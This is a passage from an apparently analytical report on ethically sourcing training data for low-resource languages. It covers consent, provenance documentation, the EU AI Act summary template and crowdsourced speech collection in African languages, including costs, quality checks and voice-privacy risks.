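
The JW300 text is still in circulation. OPUS promises to remove disputed material from its next release, but that doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. *Yankari* (2024), a paper on a newer Yoruba dataset, treats the presence of JW300 text in an older Yoruba corpus as a serious ethical and legal problem. Crawlers also keep collecting text from the site. Hutchinson reports that an audit of a preliminary version of MADLAD-400 found significant amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37 of 498 languages. In a language like Fongbe, where the site supplies most of the known text, a developer who respected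 the refusal would have very little text left.

*JWSign* (2023) describes a sign-language corpus from the same site that follows the site's terms more closely. It contains links to videos of Bible verses, and a program loads each video from jw.org for the user. The researchers also wrote to the organisation's legal offices in New York and Switzerland to ask for permission. They had received no reply when they published, and they planned to comply with any refusal. The owner can withdraw a video from the corpus by removing it from the site, but later researchers may then be unable to repeat an experiment.

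### The record for Meta's Omnilingual MT

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Meta translation models for more than 1,600 languages. The models start from Llama 3, Meta's general language model, and continue pretraining on a mixture of sources that includes about 600 million sentences of Bible text in some 1,600 languages, two billion entries from the dictionary project Panlex, and about 25 million sentences from web pages and PDFs in over 2,000 languages. The table compares the paper's account of these sources with the nine fields.

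| Field | What the account gives |
|---|---|
| Producer | Names of collections, and of the programs that made synthetic translations; no authors for web pages |
| Place | "Common Crawl" for web text, without a list of sites |
| Date | No dates for the Common Crawl snapshots |
| Language variety | Codes for language and script, with dialect codes where needed; web labels from GlotLID |
| Collection method | Detailed, including filters and a cap of 50,000 web documents per language |
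| Licence | "Many" Bible translations have permissive licences; no licence for each source |
| Site terms | Nothing |
| Consent | 18 sources came through a partner programme; nothing on what the partners agreed to |
| Later changes | Filtering steps; nothing on removal requests |

The paper fully documents language variety and collection method, the fields that matter most for translation quality, but gives the least detail on the fields a writer or publisher would look up. Some of the sizes are also unclear. Tatoeba, a collection of example sentences by volunteers, has about 25 million sentences in the summary of sources and 11 million in the text. The summary lists about 135 million sentences of synthetic translations, while a later table lists about 230 million after filtering. The smaller figure may be the portion used in training.

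Meta documented the text it commissioned more fully. For MeDLEy, a new training set, writers composed 605 paragraphs across five languages, with notes on context for the translators. Professional translators then put them into 109 low-resource languages, and the paper has an appendix on the people who did the work. Meta could record these details during the work because it was paying for the text.

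Alastruey and colleagues admit that their description of the data is "not exhaustive and detailed", which prevents others from repeating the training, and suggest that sharing the model partly makes up for this. Sharing the model lets a Zarma speaker test how well it translates Zarma, but it doesn't help the publisher of a Zarma news site find out whether Meta used its articles. The description also doesn't make clear whether any pages came from jw.org.

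### The EU's summary of training content

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models in Europe to publish a summary of the training content. Under the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, companies name the main public datasets, describe other sources such as licensed data, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

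Suppose a company scrapes a million domains and lists the largest 100,000, the smallest of which supplied 300,000 words. The Fongbe catalogue described earlier holds about 170,000 words of running text, and only about 35,000 of them come from sources other than jw.org. Even if one local site had published all 35,000, it would need more than eight times as much text to make the list. jw.org would probably be listed because it has a lot of text in many languages, but readers couldn't tell from its entry that it had supplied most of the company's Fongbe.

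A single ranking by size mostly reflects how much people publish in the big languages, so a site can be the most important source for its own language and still be one of the smallest in the crawl. The list would also leave out Amina's blog if it shares a domain with thousands of other blogs, because only the hosting company's name would appear.

The Commission could ask companies to rank sites within each language instead. A language with 30 sites would then have three on the list. Most companies already label the language of each page while building a corpus, so the ranking would take little extra work. Errors in those labels could put French sites on the Fongbe list, but Fongbe speakers could notice the mistake from the site names.

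## Obtaining consent from speakers and from communities

A developer who has traced a text to its writer can ask for permission, but a yes is not always valid consent. *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (Verhulst, Zable and colleagues, 2025) defines consent as a voluntary, informed and revocable agreement to the collection, use or sharing of data under specific conditions. Each part of that definition is hard to apply to training data.

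### What one person can agree to

Informed consent is difficult because collectors often don't know how the data will be used. Someone who records Hausa speakers in 2026 for a farm advice line can't list how strangers will use the files in 2030. But the collector does know who will hold the recordings, what they will first be used for, whether the public may download them, and which good and bad uses already exist, such as subtitles and voice cloning.

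*Free Prior and Informed Consent*, a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), deals with projects such as irrigation schemes and plantations, but its list of things to explain also suits a corpus. The list includes possible harms and benefits, and whether the project is reversible. Releasing a public dataset is not reversible, because nobody can recall the copies. A speaker who understands this and still agrees has made a real choice to accept an open-ended risk, but has not agreed to each later use.

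Specific consent, meaning agreement to stated uses, is hard to reconcile with open release. Verhulst and colleagues point out that collectors usually ask once and then treat the answer as an open-ended licence, and that asking again before every new use is impractical. A collector can offer separate choices, such as yes to speech recognition and no to voice cloning, but must then control who gets the files. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025) records a panel at which Lilian Wanzare, a Kenyan computational linguist, argued that informed consent should be a continuous process as data moves from system to system.

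Consent may also not be free even when nobody makes a threat. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 researchers and annotators working on more than 70 languages. Some described appeals to help their language that suggested the benefit to its speakers was payment enough. Others complained of being offered company merchandise for months of work. Payment also raises a problem, because FAO's definition of "free" excludes rewards. To keep payment separate from consent, a collector can pay speakers for the session whether or not they then agree to release the recording.

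Withdrawal means less and less as the data moves on:

| When a speaker withdraws | What the collector can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Delete the file and its backups | Nothing |
| After release | Drop it from the next version and tell known users | Copies that people have downloaded |
| After pretraining | Leave it out of the next model trained from scratch | Its effect on the current model |
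| After others publish the model's output | Ask them to take the output down | Text that may echo the speaker's words |

Collectors should name a date after which withdrawal applies only to later versions. Developers can also make withdrawal more effective by keeping the recordings out of pretraining and using them only to train a small add-on to the model. Deleting the add-on removes the recordings' effect, and retraining it without one speaker's recordings takes far less computation than repeating pretraining.

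### The argument for asking the community too

Even perfect individual consent leaves out people whom the collector never met. The argument for collective consent has four premises:

1. Speakers create and maintain a language together.
2. Material from a few speakers reveals things about the others and affects them.
3. Outsiders have often taken knowledge and records from these communities and kept the benefits.
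4. When a decision affects a group in these ways, the group should make it together.

If all four are true, a collector needs the community's permission as well as each contributor's.

Smart and colleagues describe languages as social constructs that communities of users share, which supports the premise that speakers create a language jointly. But joint creation alone is weak grounds for requiring a community's consent, since English speakers also created English together, and dictionary publishers are not expected to ask their permission.

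The effect on people who were not recorded matters more. Recordings of 20 people in a village of 400 might be enough to adapt a speech recogniser to the local dialect, and it could then transcribe the phone calls of the other 380. A recorded story might reveal the location of a sacred site. These risks shrink as the number of speakers grows. One more news article in Hausa, for example, reveals almost nothing about Hausa speakers.

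There is good evidence of past extraction. The UN Human Rights Council's *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by its experts on Indigenous rights, notes that others still hold cultural heritage, including human remains, taken from Indigenous peoples without consent. Extraction also happens within countries, under the guise of open collaboration, as the South African lawyer Deshni Govender told the 2025 panel. This history is a reason for distrust and stricter checks, but it doesn't show who should decide today.

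Whether a community should decide collectively is a question of values. Melissa Omino, who directs an intellectual property centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, argued on a panel that communities should own their language data as well as consent to its use. She proposed "graduated consent", in which collectors consult the community before they approach individuals, check again over time, and accept a community veto over harmful applications.

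The argument for community consent is strongest for small, identifiable communities and for shared or sensitive material, but weak for newspaper text in a language with tens of millions of speakers.

### Free, prior and informed consent

The best-developed procedure for a group decision is free, prior and informed consent, which comes from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples that the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The table gives the meaning of each word in the UN Human Rights Council study and how it might apply to a corpus.

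| Word | Meaning in the study | For a language corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No coercion or manipulation; the people choose their own representatives and help set the timetable | A grant deadline doesn't decide when the meetings end |
| Prior | Talks begin while the project is still at the design stage | The collector asks before recording or crawling |
| Informed | Clear, accurate information in a language people understand, including on reversibility and harm | The explanation covers copies, resale and training |
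| Consent | An explicit agreement, reached through the people's own procedures | A ministry's letter is not enough |

FAO lists three possible outcomes when a community is asked for consent: yes, yes with changed conditions, and no. The community can also withdraw a yes at any stage. FAO describes a flood relief project manager who treated a letter from the regional authority as an Indigenous community's consent. The agency's technical officers told the manager that this was the opposite of the procedure, which required talks with the community in its own language and time to discuss the terms.

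In 2013 India's Supreme Court affirmed that village councils in the Niyamgiri hills could accept or refuse a bauxite mine. Twelve councils met over more than a month, in heavy rain and during a busy farming season, and women were the majority at most meetings. The charity ActionAid had handed out material about the mine in the local language beforehand, and the court barred the mine's backers from coming near the meetings. The councils refused unanimously. This account comes from ActionAid itself and may be flattering, but it shows that a serious consent process can be fairly quick.

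The court could tell which villages to ask because a mine has a location, but a language corpus often has no such boundary. It is also unclear how far free, prior and informed consent covers language data. The declaration doesn't mention training data, though the 2018 study cites a World Bank group standard that requires consent for commercial use of Indigenous cultural heritage, including knowledge. That standard would seem to cover a company that trains on a people's recorded stories, but probably not one that trains on ordinary news text. The United Nations' *Report on the study on implementing free, prior and informed consent* (2023) also notes continuing debate over whether such consent is a right, a principle or a safeguard.

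Free, prior and informed consent is a right of Indigenous peoples, who number around 400 million in 90 countries by FAO's estimate. FAO identifies them by several traits, including self-identification, long-standing ties to a territory and a history of exclusion. Most speakers of many low-resource languages, probably including Hausa, don't fit that description. FAO and its partner charities recommend the same process for other local communities, but as good practice rather than as a right.

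### The CARE principles

The CARE principles apply similar ideas directly to data. Researchers from several countries, many of them Indigenous, drafted them at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's web page. They meant them to complement the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) gives the four parts:

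- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should benefit from the data, including a fair share of any value that others create from it.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples have collective and individual rights to consent to the collection and use of data. They also have a right to obtain data that helps them govern themselves.
- Responsibility: users of the data must show openly how it supports the people concerned, and help them build their own skills and infrastructure.
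- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, and assessments of harm should take their perspective. Metadata should record provenance, purpose and limits on reuse, including consent.

The invented file tape_07, the storyteller's recording whose consent form was lost, could fully meet the FAIR principles if anyone could find it, download it and play it in standard software. It would still fail the CARE principles, because nothing in the file records that she had ruled out sale.

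The 2018 study and CARE differ on who holds the right to consent. In the 2018 study, free, prior and informed consent belongs to a people, and individual members can't exercise it. CARE recognises individual consent as well. In practice, a collector can follow both by asking the community and the speaker for consent, since neither can consent for the other.

CARE is less helpful when people disagree, because it has no rule for a divided community and sets no figure for a fair share of the benefits. Its metadata requirement is the easiest part for a corpus builder to adopt immediately, and corresponds to the consent field in a provenance record.

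### Objections to collective consent

A collector rarely needs permission for a whole language, and perhaps nobody is entitled to give it. For Hausa, it is hard to imagine a body with that mandate. A village council can decide about recordings made in its village, and an association can decide about its own archive. The 2018 study notes that finding legitimate representatives can be hard, particularly where colonial rule weakened a people's institutions or scattered its members. Where no suitable body exists, the collector can consult several groups and report having done so, without claiming collective consent.

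Local leaders might also block speakers who want to take part. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that a focus on communal welfare has sometimes restricted individual rights, and they advise researchers to study local power relations before collecting data. Verhulst and colleagues don't think communities should override rights such as privacy. According to the 2018 study, consultation should include women, young people and people with disabilities, and the written record should include dissenting views. These safeguards help, but they don't settle what happens when a speaker wants to take part and the council refuses. A reasonable rule is that the council's refusal covers shared material, such as ceremonies or an archive, while a speaker may offer her own blog posts to anyone she likes.

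Languages also cross borders, as Smart and colleagues note of Hausa, which a colonial boundary split between Nigeria and Niger. A council near Kano can't consent for speakers in Niger, yet a model trained on Kano recordings will more or less work on both sides. FAO tells project managers to look for neighbouring and seasonal communities with a claim on the same land. The equivalent for a corpus is to record where each speaker lives and consult across the border when the material or its likely effects are shared.

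Strict consent rules may place the greatest burden on the people most likely to follow them. Masakhane stopped using the JW300 corpus, while text from the same site appeared in a preliminary version of a Google corpus, which is a good reason not to rely on goodwill alone. Verhulst and colleagues propose a "social licence", an agreement in which a community sets terms for reuse, but their toolkit covers only how to establish and document those terms and leaves enforcement to later research. Until someone can enforce the terms, funders and buyers could at least ask large companies the same questions they ask university labs, and require less paperwork for small, reversible projects.

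Delay can also do harm. Verhulst and colleagues argue that opting out isn't a viable alternative for poorer countries, because people whose data is missing get tools that work badly for them. A clinic that needs a translation tool this year can't wait for five years of meetings. But a community may need other things more urgently than a chatbot, such as the affordable internet, fonts and typing tools that Smart and colleagues suggest. They also argue that researchers should respect communities that don't want their language digitised at all. The developer can start with material whose owners have already agreed, so that only work on the disputed material is delayed.

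### Public text and the choice between opting in and opting out

Many developers think they need no permission to train on text from the open web. People who publish a page expect strangers to read it and learn from it. Pretraining on the page changes the model's parameters only slightly, and one writer's effect is usually tiny. There are too many writers to ask, and many are anonymous or dead. Some countries' laws also allow training without permission, at least for research.

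The main reply is that publishing text for people to read does not amount to agreeing to its use in training, even where the law permits that use. Amina wrote for people interested in farming near Kano. She may not have expected a company to train a system on her writing and sell it to produce Hausa text, possibly in competition with the journalists and translators whose work it was also trained on.

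The practical arguments against seeking consent weaken as a language gets smaller. If 200 sites hold nearly all of a language's web text and each takes two hours to contact, asking all of them takes 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. A single source may also have a large effect, as with jw.org in Fongbe. However, the worry that refusals will leave too little text is stronger for a small language.

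Opting out is the usual compromise. An opt-out rule treats silence as consent, while an opt-in rule treats it as refusal. Verhulst and colleagues contrast EU data protection law, which requires a positive action to show consent, with the common American practice of giving notice and treating continued use as agreement. Suppose a Hausa forum with 1,000 writers posts a notice that a developer wants their messages. Eighty people agree, 20 refuse and 900 don't reply. The developer gets the text of 80 writers under opt-in and 980 under opt-out, although nobody knows how many of the 900 saw the notice.

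EU copyright law also uses an opt-out for commercial text mining. A company may mine text it can lawfully access unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For web pages, this generally requires a machine-readable signal such as robots.txt, so Amina's request in Hausa might not count.

An opt-out is defensible for public text in a language with thousands of websites, if people hear about it in their own language and can refuse easily. Asking permission first is fairer and feasible for voice recordings, private messages and languages with a handful of sources.

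### What people say they want

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among 212 members of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Among 76 people who research or build AI, 64% were against and 31% in favour. Loakman and Lin suggest that AI researchers and developers may find licensing slow and expensive, and may also benefit personally from faster development.

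The interval formula used earlier for audits gives the practitioners' figure a range of about 53% to 74% from chance alone. Recruitment is a bigger worry. The researchers found respondents through university mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange site, and critics may be overrepresented, since 83% of the public group thought AI's current effect on society was negative. The survey was in English, most respondents were European, and it reached no rural communities with little access to technology. It is good evidence that many people reject the idea that public means free to use, but it is only weak evidence of what Hausa or Fongbe speakers think.

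Ousidhoum and colleagues surveyed people who work on low-resource languages, though more about credit than consent. Over 67% reported that they had at least once not received proper credit, such as payment or authorship. Of those who had spent at least a day on annotation, 40% reported negative experiences. The survey was shared through research networks and social media, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond.

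Omino's account comes closer to describing what communities want. She told the 2025 panel that most of those she had consulted preferred something lasting that the whole language community could use, and that royalties didn't quite meet that wish. She gave no numbers, and she was arguing for a new licence. None of the three sources draws on a survey that asked a broad sample of speakers, in their own language, whether they would let developers train on their posts or recordings. A few hundred interviews in Hausa, with separate questions about public posts and voice recordings, and about local and foreign companies, would be a big improvement.

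### Whom to ask, and what to do after a refusal

The right order depends on the material.

| Material | Whom to ask, in order | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blog | The writer | Leave out any page that asks people to write first |
| Forum | The moderators, then the writers through a notice in their language | Use only posts whose writers agree, or run a well-publicised opt-out if the language has many other sources |
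| News site or published translation | The publisher, who may have to check its contracts with writers | Leave it out |
| New recordings | The community's chosen body, then each speaker | Don't record |
| Old recordings | The archive, the community, then the speakers or their families | Keep them out of any public corpus |

A collector planning recordings should start with a one-page explanation in the local language, before fixing the design. The collector should then ask several people, including some outside the leadership, "Who can legitimately decide for the community?" and let the body they identify choose how and when to meet. After the community agrees, the collector asks each speaker in private, so that a refusal doesn't embarrass anyone, and uses a consent form for each recording.

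Verhulst and colleagues organise their questionnaire for communities around why, what, who, how, when and where. A written agreement for an invented village project might answer them like this:

| Question | Answer in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Why | To build a speech recogniser for the local clinic |
| What | 40 hours of conversation, with no ceremonies or children's voices |
| Who | The university; nobody else without a new request to the council |
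| How | Speech recognition only, with no voice cloning |
| When | Three years, then renewal; full withdrawal until training starts, and removal from later versions after that |
| Where | A server at the university, with a copy for the village school |

The agreement should also cover benefits, disputes and objections from within the community. By the 2018 study's standard, a general statement of consent is not enough if it doesn't cover a project's later phases, so a new use requires going back to the council.

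If the community refuses, the collector can ask once whether it objects to the project itself or to part of the terms or process. The study recognises all of these objections, and distrust of the whole exercise, as grounds for withholding consent. It is reasonable to submit a changed proposal if the community invites one, but repeated requests would put pressure on the community.

After a community's final refusal, the collector deletes any trial recordings and doesn't seek the same shared material from individual members or from Common Crawl. Speakers can still offer their own writing. If the community agrees, the collector notes the refusal and its date in the project's public documentation, so that the next team knows about it before making the trip.

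## Crowdsourcing new text and speech

Collectors who have permission still have to get usable material from hundreds of people, most of whom have never recorded or written anything for a dataset. Swivuriso, the South African part of the African Next Voices programme, is a well-documented example. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes about 3,000 hours of speech in seven languages, on subjects such as farming, health and transport. The Gates Foundation and Meta paid for the work.

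They also fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on 50 and then 150 hours of each language. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

| Language | Hours | Speakers | Clips by women | Clips by people under 30 | Error rate, 50 hours | Error rate, 150 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
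| isiZulu | 503 | 482 | 57% | 56% | 31.7% | 23.0% |
| isiXhosa | 504 | 485 | 61% | 52% | 39.6% | 26.1% |
| Sesotho | 504 | 480 | 55% | 64% | 24.5% | 19.8% |
| Setswana | 502 | 487 | 70% | 68% | 20.1% | 14.9% |
| Xitsonga | 500 | 198 | 54% | 76% | 24.6% | 17.4% |
| Tshivenda | 251 | 104 | 57% | 80% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| isiNdebele | 252 | 104 | 79% | 71% | 30.4% | 22.2% |

The target was about an hour from each speaker. Far fewer people recorded Xitsonga, Tshivenda and isiNdebele, so each of those speakers contributed about two and a half hours.

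*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan part of the same programme, and *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google collection made with five African partners. Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere, gathered written prompts and answers for training chatbots. Mozilla's *Release live* (2025) gives the Common Voice total for December 2025. The June 2026 version added 598 hours, according to the *Release live* for that version.

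| Project | What people produce | Languages | Size | What contributors get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swivuriso | Read and spontaneous speech | 7 | 3,016 hours | Pay that varies by language |
| AfriVoices-KE | Read and spontaneous speech | 5 | 3,005 hours | About $15 per accepted hour |
| WAXAL | Descriptions of pictures, plus studio readings | 27 | 14,140 hours (2,340 transcribed), plus 247 in the studio | Pay for transcribers |
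| Common Voice | Mostly read sentences | 289 | 38,932 hours (25,886 validated) | Nothing; they are volunteers |
| All Voices | Translations in text and speech | 40 | 12,628 hours, counting existing datasets | A place on a leaderboard |
| Aya | Written prompts and answers | 65 | About 204,000 pairs | Nothing; they are volunteers |

### Recruiting speakers

Marivate and colleagues advertised online and worked through universities and community groups. Each applicant sent a short voice sample, which a team for the relevant language judged. To reduce fraud, applicants also had to show an identity document and pass a face check.

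Such checks stop people from registering more than once, but they also put people off. Many Kenyan participants were uncomfortable giving their ID and phone numbers, and some doubted the project's intentions or expected cash on the spot. Wanzare and colleagues recruited mainly through local mobilisers, often respected figures in the community, and kept in touch with speakers through WhatsApp groups.

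Common Voice has no such hurdles, so its size in each language depends on how many people volunteer. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 3,766 hours from 99,724 speakers of English and 3,891 hours from 36,911 speakers of Catalan, a far smaller language. In *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026), Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash report that the Pashto collection grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 hours in 2025.

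Relying on volunteers makes sense where an active movement already exists, as it does for Catalan. A paid project can set quotas and reach people who can't give their time for free.

Each Swivuriso speaker signed a consent contract before getting access to the recording platform. In *Digitisation of Oral Data for NLP of Low-Resource Languages*, Chidi, Manukuza and colleagues advise collectors to write the consent form in the speaker's own language and explain it aloud. All Voices lets contributors withdraw consent at any time, but it also offers each approved translation as source text for the next translator. If a contributor withdraws, the translations that others made from her sentence remain unless the platform traces and deletes them too.

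### Choosing what people read or talk about

Read speech is easier to collect than spontaneous speech, because the script serves as the transcript. In Kenya, reviewers rejected 1.5% to 5% of read clips and 6% to 17% of spontaneous ones. But read speech has little of the slang, hesitation and language-mixing of ordinary talk, and the speakers must be able to read the language.

A speech recogniser trained only on people reading scripts can do badly on other kinds of speech. Marivate and colleagues trained one model on Swivuriso and another on an older South African collection of read sentences. The model trained on read sentences had an error rate of 14% on its own kind of speech and 71% on Swivuriso. The Swivuriso model had error rates of 24% on its own kind of speech and 29% on the older collection. The two collections also differ in age, subject and recording conditions, so reading explains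 only part of the gap.

For spontaneous speech, Swivuriso's language teams, usually of three people, wrote at least 2,000 prompts per language directly in that language. They preferred questions that draw out a longer answer, such as why someone likes a certain fruit. The Kenyan team wrote its prompts in English or Swahili and translated them into all five languages, so each language had less influence on the choice of topics. Chidi and colleagues advise showing prompts in a common language such as English, so that the question doesn't suggest words for the answer. That excludes people who don't read English. WAXAL uses pictures, which avoid both problems.

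Finding text for people to read aloud is difficult. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) describes contributors in Kenya who wanted to use the Bible, but most translations into local languages are under copyright. Swivuriso's scripts came from a farming magazine, a government publication, Wikipedia and manuals for goat keepers. The team ran language identification on the text without a strict confidence cut-off, and some English got through. One speaker translated parts of an English line into isiZulu while reading it, so the recording doesn't match the script used as its transcript.

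This helps explain why, in two of the three languages with published results, the error rate was higher on read speech than on spontaneous speech, even though read speech ought to be easier to recognise. The rates were 20.9% on read clips and 17.8% on spontaneous ones for isiZulu, and 22.6% and 15.3% for Sesotho. Only Tshivenda had a lower error rate on read clips, at 6.7% compared with 15.2% on spontaneous ones.

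### Recording and checking

Swivuriso's speakers mostly recorded at home. The platform tested the microphone and the background noise first, and limited each session to 20 minutes so that voices didn't tire. The Kenyan app crashed often in its early weeks, used a lot of mobile data, and didn't work reliably on older budget phones, so it excluded some of the poorest speakers.

In both projects, reviewers listened to each recording before trained speakers transcribed it, and another person checked transcripts. WAXAL's partners rejected 5.1% of the audio. They had a second person independently transcribe over 30% of the transcribed clips, and the two versions differed in 4.8% of characters. Transcribers need a rule for words from other languages. The Kenyan team kept and tagged them. The project in *Building low-resource African language corpora* replaced them with words in the target language,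 so its transcripts don't match the audio in those places.

To decide how many people should check each clip, suppose 10% of clips are bad, and a listener wrongly passes 20% of bad clips and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones.

| Rule | Good clips kept (of 90) | Bad clips passed (of 10) | Bad share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listener decides | 85.5 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| Two listeners must both approve | 81.2 | 0.4 | 0.5% |
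| Two listeners, and a third if they disagree | 89.3 | 1.0 | 1.2% |

The third rule needs only about 2.1 listens per clip and loses almost no good speech, so it suits a language with few hours of recordings. The calculation assumes that listeners make mistakes independently. If all of them come from the capital and think a rural accent is wrong, adding more of them won't help.

All Voices accepts a translation once it has at least six votes for it and no more than two against. Few bad translations would pass, but in a language with a dozen active users, many good ones might never collect six votes. Common Voice has a similar shortage of listeners. By December 2025, volunteers had validated 66% of its hours overall, but only 35% of those in Pashto (976 of 2,769). The rest either failed validation or are still waiting for it.

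Weak checking can waste a large collection. CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that works on language access, reports that one type of model reached an error rate of 9.7% with 200 hours of Swahili but never got below 25.2% with about 140 hours of Kikuyu. The Kikuyu files had missing transcripts, letters encoded in two ways, and undocumented tags in the text.

Gatere (2026), in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, found similar faults in the Kenyan African Next Voices files. Of 117,564 Dholuo training clips, 12,164 had no transcript and 1,913 had transcripts with corrupted characters. Many of the missing transcripts had probably not been made yet, since Wanzare and colleagues had transcribed only 60% of the spontaneous Dholuo. A script could find all these faults in minutes, before release.

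### What 100 hours costs

Swivuriso reports that pay varied by language but gives no amounts. Wanzare and colleagues publish a rate for nearly every job in Kenyan shillings (about 130 to the dollar), so the budget below uses those rates.

| Item | Rate in shillings | 100 hours of read speech | 100 hours of spontaneous speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences or prompts | 10 each | 900,000 | 20,000 |
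| Speakers | 2,000 per accepted hour | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Checking recordings | 3 per clip | 270,000 | 20,000 |
| Transcription | 5,000 per hour | 0 | 500,000 |
| Review of transcripts | 3,500 per hour | 0 | 350,000 |
| Recruitment coordinators | 700 per speaker | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Training days | Daily allowances | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| Total | | 1,550,000 ($11,900) | 1,270,000 ($9,800) |

The assumptions are:

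- 100 speakers record one accepted hour each.
- Read speech takes 900 sentences per accepted hour, the middle of the range from the Kenyan pilots, and one person reads each sentence. At the dataset's average of six seconds a clip, 600 would be enough.
- Spontaneous clips last 55 seconds, and speakers share 2,000 prompts.
- One person checks each clip. The published checking rate is for spontaneous speech, and the budget applies it to both kinds.
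- An hour of transcription or review means an hour of audio.
- Two mobilisers run five training days for 20 speakers each, staying overnight.

Salaries, software and storage are extra, and so is the time spent on clips that reviewers reject.

Commissioning new sentences makes read speech more expensive than spontaneous speech. With free text, the total for read speech falls to 650,000 shillings ($5,000). The transcription assumption is the least certain, because it is unclear whether the published rate is per hour of audio or per hour of work. It is more likely per hour of audio, since $38 for an hour's work would be far above the other rates. If it is per hour of work, and an hour of audio takes six hours to transcribe and two to review, the total for spontaneous speech rises to about $31,700.

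Speakers receive less than a sixth of the spontaneous budget. Raising their pay by half would add only 8% to the total.

A hundred hours of speech is enough for a rough speech recogniser. Averaged over Swivuriso's seven languages, the word error rate was 26.9% with 50 hours, 19.6% with 150 and 17.9% with 250. CLEAR Global reports 10.9% for 100 hours of Kinyarwanda and 9.8% for 200. So 100 hours might produce a recogniser that gets between one word in nine and one in four wrong, and a second hundred would improve it less than the first.

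### Who is missing, and what shouldn't be there

Recruiters find young and educated people most easily. The Kenyan project set quotas of half women and at least 15% from each age group, but 41% of its contributors were women and 5% were known to be over 40. About 64% had been to college or university. In Swivuriso, women recorded 62% of the clips, and speakers aged 50 or over recorded 1.5%. A speech recogniser trained on these recordings may work better for young, educated speakers than for older people, who have more need of a phone they can talk to.

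Dialect skew is sometimes deliberate. All the Kenyan Somali recordings are in the dialect that serves as the written standard, and 97% of the Maasai ones are in one of two varieties. Chidi and colleagues recommend starting with a central dialect and adding others later, which is sensible only if there is funding to add them.

Dropout is harder to measure. The Kenyan app had over 12,000 active users, but only 4,677 people have recordings in the dataset. Some of the others were reviewers or transcribers, but most probably gave up or never had a clip accepted.

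Writing tasks are open to a different abuse. At 10 shillings a sentence, a translator who pastes the English into a translation program earns far more per hour than one who does the work. Detectors do poorly on single sentences, as the tests in Swahili and Afrikaans showed. Collectors are better placed to catch the abuse because they can watch the work being done. For example, they can see that a 20-word translation entered in four seconds was not typed by hand.

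| Fault | How it shows in the data | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few women, men or older people | Higher error rates on test clips from the missing group | Weekly counts of accepted hours against the quotas |
| One dialect dominates | Other dialects' ordinary words come out as errors | Published hours per dialect, and a separate test set for each |
| Unsuitable or translated prompts | Recordings differ from their scripts; phrasing follows English | A speaker who reads every prompt first, and a button to skip or report one |
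| Pasted machine output | Long runs of near-matches with a translation program | Logs of typing and pasting, and comparison with the common programs |
| Weak checking | Empty transcripts, stray tags, error rates that stop falling | Automatic file checks, and a second listener |
| Dropout | A few voices supply most of the hours | A cap on hours per speaker, and prompt payment |

### Releasing a voice

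A voice recording identifies its speaker even after the collector removes the name, while a text without a name often has little in it to show who wrote it. Diack and colleagues used speaker recognition software to check WAXAL's studio recordings. On a scale where 1 means identical, clips of the same actor averaged 0.79 and clips of different actors about 0.25. Anyone with another recording of a contributor, such as a voicemail or a radio interview, could use such software to look for that person in a public dataset.

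The risk is greater in small groups. Swivuriso replaces names with codes but publishes each speaker's gender and age range. Speakers aged 40 to 49 recorded 1,973 of the 51,262 isiNdebele clips. If each recorded the average number of clips per speaker, there are about four of them, and a colleague or neighbour could probably tell them apart by voice.

The other danger is voice cloning. Some current tools can imitate a voice from less than a minute of speech, and Swivuriso contains an hour or more of speech from each person. A fraudster could use a clone to phone a speaker's relatives and ask for money, and the speaker could not change their voice as they would a leaked password.

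Someone who agreed to help software recognise isiNdebele agreed that it would learn how people pronounce the words, but not that a company may sell a synthetic version of her voice, that the police may match her recording to a phone call, or that a lender may guess her home region from her accent. WAXAL's partners partly separated these purposes by recruiting 103 voice actors for speech synthesis, apart from the 5,021 people who described pictures, and recording the actors in studios.

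Several projects publish rules against misuse. Swivuriso has a statement against voice cloning alongside its open licence. Mozilla's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 1.0* prohibits users from trying to identify speakers. Neither rule can stop someone who has already downloaded the files from misusing them.

Besides offering a separate choice about voice cloning, collectors can reduce the harm before release by publishing broader age groups. Removing the speaker codes is of limited use, because speaker recognition software could regroup most of the clips without them. Researchers also need the codes to keep any voice from appearing in both the training and test data, a mistake that Diack and colleagues had to correct in 13 languages after their first version. For a language with a hundred recorded speakers, it is safer to keep the full recordings off public sites and give them only to users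 who have signed for them.

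## Data collection led by language communities

In a community-led project, speakers of the language set the terms of the work, whereas contributors to a crowdsourcing project work on someone else's terms. Funders like the label "community-led", so applicants have a reason to use it loosely. Four facts help in checking whether it fits a project: who set the aim, who did the work, who controls the result, and whose names are on the paper.

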